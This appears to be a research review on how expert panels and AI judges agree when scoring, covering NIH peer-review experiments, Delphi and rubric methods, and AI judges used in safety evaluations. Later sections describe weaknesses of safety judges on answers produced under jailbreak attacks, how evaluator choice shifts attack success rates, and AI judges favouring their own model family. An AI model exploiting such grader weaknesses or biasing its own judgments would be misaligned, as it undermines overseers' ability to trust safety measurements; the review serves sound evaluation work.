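Discussion made reviewers within a panel agree more, but it did not make panels agree with each other, which someone watching a single panel would probably miss. Before the meetings, alpha for all the reviewers together was only 0.08. Afterwards, alpha within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so one panel's final score for an application gave no indication of what another panel would decide. For example, three panels gave one application averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 before discussion, and 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0 afterwards. A fourth panel never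 discussed it.

Pier and colleagues' figures suggest that discussion created agreement within panels but not between them. They only partly support the paper's stronger conclusion that panels agreed less with each other after discussion than before. The agreement figure of 0.23 before discussion covers all applications, while the −0.05 afterwards covers only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was already about zero before discussion, probably because these applications all had similarly good averages. The average range of panels' scores for the same application did widen, from 0.7 points to 1.3. But a panel discussed only applications to which it had given a good average, and it could give them any score afterwards, so some widening was likely anyway.

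Two earlier experiments had similar results. Fogelholm and colleagues gave the same 65 Finnish grant applications to two panels and found that discussion did not improve reliability. Hofer and colleagues had pairs of reviewers judge the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between pairs, according to *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020).

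### How a panel settles on its own standard

Suppose two panels of three experts score the danger of the same AI model's answer from 0 to 10, and before discussion the scores on both panels are 3, 5 and 7. On one panel, the expert who gave a 3 argues that the answer leaves out a crucial step, and the scores become 3, 3 and 4. On the other, the expert who gave a 7 argues that a user could easily find that step elsewhere, and the scores become 6, 7 and 7. Both arguments may be good, but each panel heard only one of them. The scores on each panel are now within a point of each other, but the panels' averages, which were both 5, are now 3.3 and 6.7.

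Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of reliability. In Pier and colleagues' data from before the meetings, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.084. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts from this that the averages of three reviewers should agree at about 0.22, and the panels' averages agreed at 0.23. After discussion, agreement among reviewers on the same panel was 0.55, which would imply a reliability of 0.79 for their average, but different panels' averages agreed at only 0.10. The formula fails after discussion because it assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and reviewers who have just persuaded each other do not.

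Panels also develop their own understanding of what the numbers mean. The NIH scale described each number with a single adjective, such as "exceptional" or "outstanding", and left reviewers to interpret it. Pier and colleagues counted 71 occasions when someone justified a score or challenged a colleague's. On one panel, all three reviewers had announced a 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems. All three then changed their scores to 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3. Panels with more challenges also changed scores more often, but a comparison of four panels can't show that the challenges caused the changes.

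NIH procedure also produces some of the agreement. Panel members not assigned to an application are expected to score it within the range of the assigned reviewers' final scores, or to tell the panel if they score outside it. If all three assigned reviewers have moved to a 5, a member who would have given a 3 has to either disagree openly or give a 5.

### What happens when experts see each other's scores

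Experts can converge without hearing any arguments. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had researchers at seven US medical schools score proposals online, then showed 247 of them artificial scores presented as those of other, anonymous reviewers. The researchers changed their own scores 47% of the time. This was a reasonable response to what looked like colleagues' opinions, but the artificial scores contained no information about the proposals, so any extra agreement did not come from knowing more about them.

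Some reviewers were easier to influence than others. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited researchers changed theirs 24% less often than others. These differences appeared even though the scores were anonymous. Adding one junior expert with a different view may therefore hardly change a panel's verdict.

Criticism also had more influence than praise. Reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports the same asymmetry among 369 evaluators, probably including many of the same people.

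The effect of this asymmetry on a safety panel depends on what the experts are criticising. If they are reviewing a safety case, critics will tend to pull their colleagues' scores down, which makes the panel more cautious. If they are scoring an attack plan, criticism makes the plan look less workable and the model look safer. RAND's adjudicators were judging attack plans, and their scores fell after their meeting.

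Speaking order may matter less than organisers fear. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at the ICML conference with papers on which reviewers disagreed. For some papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion and the least favourable one to respond, and for the others they reversed the order. If reviewers follow the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group, but they found no evidence of this. The result may not apply to in-person meetings, because ICML reviewers had already written full reviews and could ignore the discussion.

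Giving a score before the discussion doesn't seem to make experts reluctant to change it. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), one group of researchers scored a flawed version of a paper and then rescored it after a correction, while another group saw only the corrected version. The first group's revised scores were not significantly different from the second group's scores. Organisers can therefore collect separate scores first without much worry that experts will cling to them.

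Discussion also changes few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Adding different kinds of reviewers may change more. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a review of attempts to improve the process, describes a funder that added patients and other stakeholders in a second phase. Only 13 of the 25 top-scoring proposals after that phase had been in the top 25 before it.

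### Delphi, IDEA and the Mediating Assessments Protocol

Structured procedures are meant to let experts learn from each other's arguments without feeling pressure to agree. In the Delphi method, this usually works as follows:

1. Experts receive the same question and evidence, and each gives a score and reasons in private.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the scores and reasons.
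3. Experts revise their scores in private.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps for a set number of rounds or until the scores stop changing, and then takes the median or mean.

A 1999 review of experiments by Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi groups with simple averages of separate judgments. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Many of these experiments used questions with known answers and students as participants, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety experts. Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment also shows that experts may simply move towards the group if they are sent a summary without reasons. An organiser who continues until the experts agree can't use their agreement as evidence that they are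 right.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version for numerical estimates. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. They don't have to reach a consensus. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

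Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups. All the groups estimated the same 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. When the true values became known, the group averages were almost always better than the individual estimates, and discussion had improved both. The organiser of a safety panel could copy this design with as few as two groups, to see whether they reach the same result and whether each becomes more confident.

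Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the Mediating Assessments Protocol for large one-off decisions, such as whether to buy a company. For the release of an AI model, it could work like this:

1. Before seeing the evidence, the panel chooses a few separate questions, such as how much the model helps attackers, how well its safeguards work and how quickly the developer would notice misuse.
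2. Experts or analysts answer each question separately, without knowing the answers to the others where possible.
3. The panel takes one question at a time. Members score it privately, discuss it and score it again.
4. Only after finishing all the questions do members consider the overall verdict. They may use their intuition, but they have all the separate scores in front of them.

The main purpose of scoring questions separately is to prevent a strong first impression from influencing every score. Suppose an expert's error on each of six questions is typically 2 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the six scores has a typical error of about 0.8 points. If a general impression makes the errors correlate at 0.5, the average's typical error rises to about 1.5 points.

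The best-known evidence for this approach comes from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers who scored each recruit on six separate traits predicted later performance better than earlier interviewers had with a single overall impression. An intuitive overall score also worked well if the interviewer gave it after scoring the traits. These results support delaying the overall judgment, but the work did not test the full protocol, and it measured accuracy rather than agreement between panels.

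### What a rubric can settle

Panelists who don't know each other can share a standard only if someone writes it down. A rubric can include a worked example for each score, so that experts can compare a new answer with one that earned a 2 or a 4. It can also replace vague terms with observable criteria. For example, reviewers could answer yes or no to whether contractors can use a company's whistleblowing policy and whether staff can report to someone outside the company, instead of rating how "strong" the policy is.

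*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute scores, from 0 to 10, a model's instructions for scientific procedures, such as making petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. To get a given score, an answer must meet the criteria for that score and every lower one. An answer that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work.

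With such a rubric, a single item can have a large effect. Two answers that lack the same component may both score 2, even if adding it would raise the first to 3 and the second to 8. If two experts disagree about whether the second answer contains that component, one could give it a 2 and the other an 8. The institute therefore also calculates a separate total, in which each item is worth 1 to 4 points depending on its importance and difficulty. The same disagreement would change this total by only a few points.

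Rubrics can also emphasize items that are easy to score over more important ones. When experts rechecked some of the petunia answers that an automatic grader had scored 5 or higher, they downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the answer suggested only a generic vector (the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), while the rubric required a specific one. The experts followed the rubric closely rather than using their own judgment. Graders with the right training would probably agree on whether an answer names a specific vector, but Pencharz and colleagues question whether naming one makes the procedure much more likely to work.

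A rubric can also lead every expert to make the same mistake. If an answer uses a valid method that the rubric's writers did not think of, everyone who follows the rubric will give it a low score. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the experts would then agree that a model was less capable than it is. Adding a question about whether the answer would work by a method the rubric doesn't cover would reduce this risk, though experts would probably agree less on that question than on the others.

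The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators may need to revise a rubric after seeing early outputs, and advises them to record each change and its effect on the results. When scores will be used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, it would be best to finish these revisions on practice answers, because a change made after the real scores are known could move the model across the threshold.

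The evidence that rubrics raise agreement is encouraging but indirect. The clinicians with the suicide-risk rubric agreed far more than the psychiatrists did, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The HealthBench physicians often disagreed despite having specific criteria. None of these studies randomly assigned experts to one of two rubrics and had them grade the same answers, which would be a better test. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* reports better results with a single rubric than with separate criteria, so splitting a judgment into parts does not always help, at least for AI graders.

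Hesselberg and colleagues, who studied four Norwegian funders, also expect only small gains from clearer criteria and more structured reviews, though they did not test either directly. They found that reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than others, and that disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years.

### The NIH's new criteria

The NIH changed its rubric for most research grants in 2025. Reviewers used to score five criteria from 1 to 9 and give an overall score. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they now score only two factors: the importance of the research, and its rigour and feasibility. They judge the applicant's expertise and resources as either sufficient or not, and must explain any gaps. All three factors still influence the overall score.

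The NIH wanted to simplify reviewing and reduce the influence of scientific reputation, which is different from making reviewers agree. In Forscher and colleagues' study, reviewers agreed most about the applicant's quality, so if the new criteria make reviewers pay less attention to reputation, their scores could become less reliable but more valid.

An important difference from the Mediating Assessments Protocol is that the new system puts overall scores before the reasons for them. The NIH's *Reviewer Guide* tells assigned reviewers to announce their overall scores to the panel at the start of the discussion and then explain them factor by factor. The NIH could easily test the reverse order by randomly choosing which panels use it.

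*Progress on Implementation of the Simplified Review Framework* (NIH, 2025) describes how the officers who run NIH's panels prepared reviewers for the change. They met with all their reviewers, read their written reviews and gave feedback before the panel meeting. This may help reviewers on different panels use the scale in the same way. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) had recommended training these officers and the panels' chairs to notice when a panel is developing its own scoring standard.

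NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026) presents early results as video interviews with panel chairs about their impressions. Chairs can say whether discussions have become easier, but each sees only one panel's verdict on an application, so they can't tell whether another panel would agree. Comparing scores from before and after 2025 would also be hard to interpret, because the NIH made emergency changes to peer review in the same period. Giving a random sample of applications to two panels would show much more clearly whether panels agree.

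### What training can and can't change

In frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for people who rate employees' performance, trainers define each quality and show what good, average and poor performance look like. Trainees then rate practice cases, compare their ratings with scores set by experts and learn the reasons for any differences. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that the training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. But accuracy here mostly means closeness to the experts' scores, so if the experts are wrong, trainees will all learn the same mistake.

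*Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Sattler and colleagues in which an 11-minute training video for grant reviewers raised reliability from 0.61 to 0.89. Participants read descriptions that matched particular points on the rating scale and chose the right number for each, but they did not review any proposals. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn what a scale means, but it did not test whether they would agree on which description fits a real proposal.

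Hesselberg and colleagues ran their own trial with real proposals, randomly assigning 42 reviewers at a Norwegian foundation to one of two kinds of feedback. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scores with the whole committee's, and the other received a single general report. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average difference between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. The two improvements were not significantly different.

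Both groups may have benefited from feedback, since the general report also showed how the committee had distributed its scores. The trial can't rule this out because every group received a report. But there is good reason to expect little from individual feedback, because reviewers learn from it that they are stricter than their colleagues but not why they disagree about a particular proposal, and most disagreement in grant review is about particular proposals. The psychiatrists did discuss particular cases in their 90-minute session on mental health answers, but they still applied different standards afterwards.

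Training may also wear off. Tom Lumley and Tim McNamara compared how strictly examiners scored a spoken English test for health professionals at two training sessions 18 months apart and in a later live test. The examiners' strictness changed enough to suggest that they needed new training before each round of testing. Safety panels may meet only when a developer has a new model, so experts who trained for the previous model should probably score some practice cases again.

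### Steps for a safety panel

The evidence supports the following steps, in this order:

1. Write down what each score means, with worked examples and criteria that experts can check, and revise the rubric on practice answers. Support is moderate. Panels with specific rubrics usually agree more, but the comparisons also differ in other ways, and a rubric can make experts agree on the wrong thing.
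2. Train the experts on practice cases shortly before they score the real ones, and explain the correct scores. Support is moderate for teaching a standard but weak for increasing agreement on difficult real cases. Pier and colleagues also suggest that every panel score the same few benchmark cases, a sensible idea that they did not test.
3. Collect everyone's scores and reasons before the experts see each other's. Support is strong, because experts change their scores even in response to uninformative ones, and separate scores are the only ones from which the organiser can estimate reliability with the usual formulas.
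4. Discuss one criterion at a time, concentrate on evidence, and leave the overall verdict until last. Support is limited, since it comes mainly from job interviews and similar tasks.
5. Let the experts rescore in private, without requiring consensus, and keep both sets of scores. Support is moderate for accuracy, from experiments with Delphi and IDEA, but weak for agreement between panels.
6. Give at least some cases to a second panel that has no contact with the first. Support is strong, because in Pier and colleagues' experiment only the comparison between panels revealed that the agreement was local. A second panel doesn't make the first one more consistent, but it shows whether the other steps have worked.

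## Can AI judges make the scoring more consistent?

An AI judge is a language model that scores outputs or arguments in place of a human rater. It can apply one rubric to thousands of answers without getting tired or being influenced by colleagues, so it might remove much of the noise in a panel's scores. An organiser has to check separately whether the judge gives the same score when it repeats an evaluation, whether different AI judges agree, and whether their scores are right.

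### Does a judge repeat itself?

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small AI judges by having each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the answers exactly the same score every time, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people also scored the answers, and the judges' scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.28 and 0.34. Noise among the people can't explain these low correlations, because their average had a reliability of 0.996. Llama's scores averaged 23 points higher than the people's, which repeating the scoring would not have revealed.

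Stronger judges can also be more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which scored models' answers for signs of misalignment, Claude Haiku 4.5's repeated scores had an ICC of 0.977. Krippendorff's alpha between the study's two judges was only 0.627, just below the minimum that Krippendorff recommends. Other judges' scores vary more from run to run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on one benchmark, and alpha between runs of the same judge ranged from 0.27 to 0.56.

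Repeating an identical question also misses errors that depend on how the organiser asks it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The judges reversed their choice 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the order must have influenced them. A judge that always chose the first answer would make the same choice every time if the order stayed the same.

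### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. A majority vote among the models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

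The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli calculates how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

A hundred judges with the same correlation would be only as informative as 2.5 independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using the Dawid-Skene method recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

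Some of these errors may be reasonable answers. Kohli took a third of the questions from those people disagreed on most. If 55 people chose one label and 45 another, nine models that chose the second label would all count as wrong. Even so, asking nine models provided little more information than asking two independent ones.

### What human labels can prove

Developers usually validate an AI judge by having people label a sample of outputs and measuring how often the judge gives the same labels. This can be misleading if the people make mistakes. Suppose they mislabel 20% of the outputs. A perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time, while a judge that made all the same mistakes would agree 100% of the time and look better.

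Noise in human scores also limits how high the correlation can be. The psychiatrists who rated mental health answers had a single-rater reliability of 0.27, so even a judge that exactly predicted the average score of all possible psychiatrists would correlate with one psychiatrist's scores at only about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27). *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) recommends comparing AI reviewers with the variation among human reviewers instead of assuming that each paper has one correct score.

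Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared AI and human ratings of conference papers from 2021 to 2025. Agreement among human reviewers, measured by alpha, was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. GPT-5's ratings agreed with the human ones about as well, at 0.36 and 0.26, while DeepSeek-V3's agreed less, at 0.14 and 0.12. However, the human reviewers' agreement with each other was itself low, and GPT-5 may have seen some of the papers' public reviews during training.

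*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) found that, on newer papers, AI reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.49 but with human scores at only 0.15. The AI reviewers may have agreed partly on style. When a language model rewrote the papers without improving the science, their AI scores rose by 0.45 points. An AI judge might similarly give a safety case a higher score if the developer had used AI to polish it.

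Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predicted acceptance better than scores from AI-written reviews did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI scores. This is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, because area chairs used the reviews to decide which papers to accept. Most papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, which would make the human average less noisy.

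Some researchers deal with human disagreement by leaving out disputed items. Awuni and colleagues had two people compare 400 pairs of answers. The two people agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48, and the researchers used only those pairs. This gives cleaner labels, but it leaves out the cases where a developer would most need to know whether an AI judge can be trusted.

For dangerous capabilities, the evidence is still preliminary. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, used an automated grader to score 11 models on biology questions and instructions for common laboratory techniques. Early checks suggested that the grader scored answers as well as human experts using the same rubrics, but Persaud and colleagues write that settling the question requires a more rigorous study. They also want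 to improve how the rubrics handle the order of steps. At the UK's AI Security Institute, experts rechecked petunia answers that an automated grader had scored highly, and lowered most of the scores. The recheck exaggerates the grader's overall error rate, because high-scoring answers are more likely than average to have been scored too high. But errors in high scores matter because those scores would trigger a warning.

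### Changing the evaluator

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made a model do something it shouldn't. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this rate depends on the evaluator that decides which attempts succeeded. They ran Garak, a program that automates many kinds of attack, on three models, and scored the same attacks and answers with both Garak's own evaluators and an AI judge. Most of Garak's evaluators follow simple rules, such as searching for phrases that indicate a refusal.

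The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the overall success rate, so the rate can change by less than these figures suggest. Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of evaluator could change a reported rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This worst case assumes that all disagreements between the AI judge and a second model they used as a verifier go in the same direction.

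In the 22 unstable categories, the verifier agreed with 89% of the AI judge's labels and 72% of those from Garak's evaluators. One of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93%. The AI judge was therefore probably more accurate overall, although Garak's evaluators did better in four categories. A majority vote among three AI judges scored 88%, slightly below the best single judge. A developer could use these results to choose an evaluator for each kind of attack, but should not compare its success rate with a competitor's unless both used the same evaluators.

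### Answers produced under attack

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on answers produced under attack, which can be garbled or evasive. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack, 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. The study then tested four specialised safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

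This result applies only to answers that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled only those. The selection excluded most of the obvious refusals. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 900 refusals and is right about half of 100 difficult answers. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so it would pass an ordinary validation, even though it is no better than chance on the answers that determine the attack success rate. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because people didn't label the answers it hadn't flagged.

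False alarms matter more when testers make many attempts and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 100 independent attempts, the attack would count as successful 63% of the time even if every answer was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers before concluding that an attack worked, and correcting success rates for the share of flagged answers that people consider harmful.

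Agreement among the judges was a poor guide to accuracy. For some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Adding similar judges would not fix this, because when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, three of the judges were each right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall.

The human labels also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. An AI judge could therefore match these labels perfectly and still be poor at judging how much an answer would help someone cause harm.

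### A Delphi panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of experts to estimate the probability that particular doubts about a safety case were justified. Their version of the Delphi method works as follows:

1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receive a question and an expert role, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gives a probability.
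2. If the standard deviation of the probabilities is below 10 percentage points, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the copies see a summary of the answers and try again, for up to five rounds.
4. A weighted average gives the final probability. Copies whose estimates changed least between rounds get the most weight.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions opened after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The method's probabilities were better calibrated than those of Metaculus forecasters, who had more recent information. But good calibration does not require much knowledge of individual questions. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events were more likely.

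When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case, the results typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. For example, the estimated probability that cyber risks may outpace monitoring was 71%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. But the fifty copies of the model have the same training, and telling one to answer as an economist doesn't give it any knowledge that the others lack. If the model overestimates a risk by 30 points, all fifty copies may do so in every run. Giving more weight to copies that rarely change their estimates doesn't help, because those estimates can still be wrong.

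The validation also used events that either happened or didn't, but the claim "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date or agreed test, so nobody can check whether 71% was a good estimate. The method may still help find doubts worth investigating, particularly if human experts add information that the model lacks.

### How accurate is AI when the answers become known?

Forecasting gives better evidence of accuracy, because everyone eventually learns what happened. Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with the best bots, and in summer 2026 the two groups statistically tied. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, although it estimates the human score by extrapolating from forecasts made in 2024.

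These results show that good AI systems can match excellent human judgment on questions about real events, so we can't assume that human experts always rate more accurately. They don't show that a particular AI judge can recognise a workable weapon plan. Forecasting bots can improve between tournaments because their builders learn which predictions were wrong, but safety judges rarely get such feedback.

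AI judges are easier to weight by accuracy than human experts, who rarely have time for more than a few seed questions. An AI judge can answer hundreds, but the organiser would have to ask about results that were not in its training data, such as unpublished test scores.

### AI help for conference reviewers

Conferences have tried using AI to assist human reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which about half of the reviews were randomly selected to receive private AI feedback on vague comments, misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers updated 27% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9% of those in the control group. Two researchers, who didn't know which version was which, compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions.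 They preferred the new version 89% of the time.

The feedback had no significant effect on average score changes or acceptance rates, but reviewers could still have come to agree more or less. If two reviewers change their scores from 3 and 7 to 5 and 5, their disagreement disappears, and if they change them to 1 and 9, it grows. The average stays at 5 in both cases.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting by giving each of 22,977 papers an AI review without a score, in addition to the human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation.

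AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no control group to show whether the reviews made people agree more. Even if they did, this could be because everyone on a committee had read the same criticism. Two committees given different AI reviews could each become more united without agreeing more with each other, as happened with discussion in the NIH experiment.

NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with a more structured one. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what AI help, if any, the reviewer had. To learn whether AI makes decisions more repeatable, a conference would also have to send the same papers to separate committees with and without AI help.

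### Combining people and AI judges

A mixed panel makes sense if people and AI judges make different mistakes. In the AAAI survey, 47% of reviewers and committee members thought the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

A simple majority vote can waste this advantage. Suppose a panel consists of one person and two AI judges that always make the same mistakes. The AI judges will outvote the person whenever the person disagrees with them. It would be better to combine the AI judges into one vote and investigate when it differs from the person's.

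The organiser should also check whether a judge favours models related to it. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers. For example, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of its support, while the other judges gave them 54% on average. Comparing the Qwen judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families would have exaggerated the bias, because Qwen's answers were also better. Judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of results compared with a panel that balanced the families.

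Other studies found a less uniform pattern. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers over others of equal quality, nine did the opposite and three were almost neutral. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) concludes from earlier research that self-preference is real but small and uneven, and that much of it comes from style. Even a small bias can change the result when a score is near a threshold. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family. A developer that uses its own model to grade its next one should therefore have a person or a judge from another family grade some of the same answers.

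Many organisers would like AI judges to handle the easy cases and people to handle the disputed ones. In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions and right on 290 of those. A majority vote of the models produced 280 errors across all the questions. If people had correctly answered the 681 questions on which the models disagreed, only 29 errors would have remained. But people would have had to examine two-thirds of the questions, and nobody would have checked the 29 that the models unanimously got wrong.

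People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous cases. A sample of 100 would have contained about nine errors, enough to show that unanimous judgments were sometimes wrong. A safety panel would need a separate sample for each type of harm, because a judge may be reliable on violent threats but miss most dangerous chemistry.
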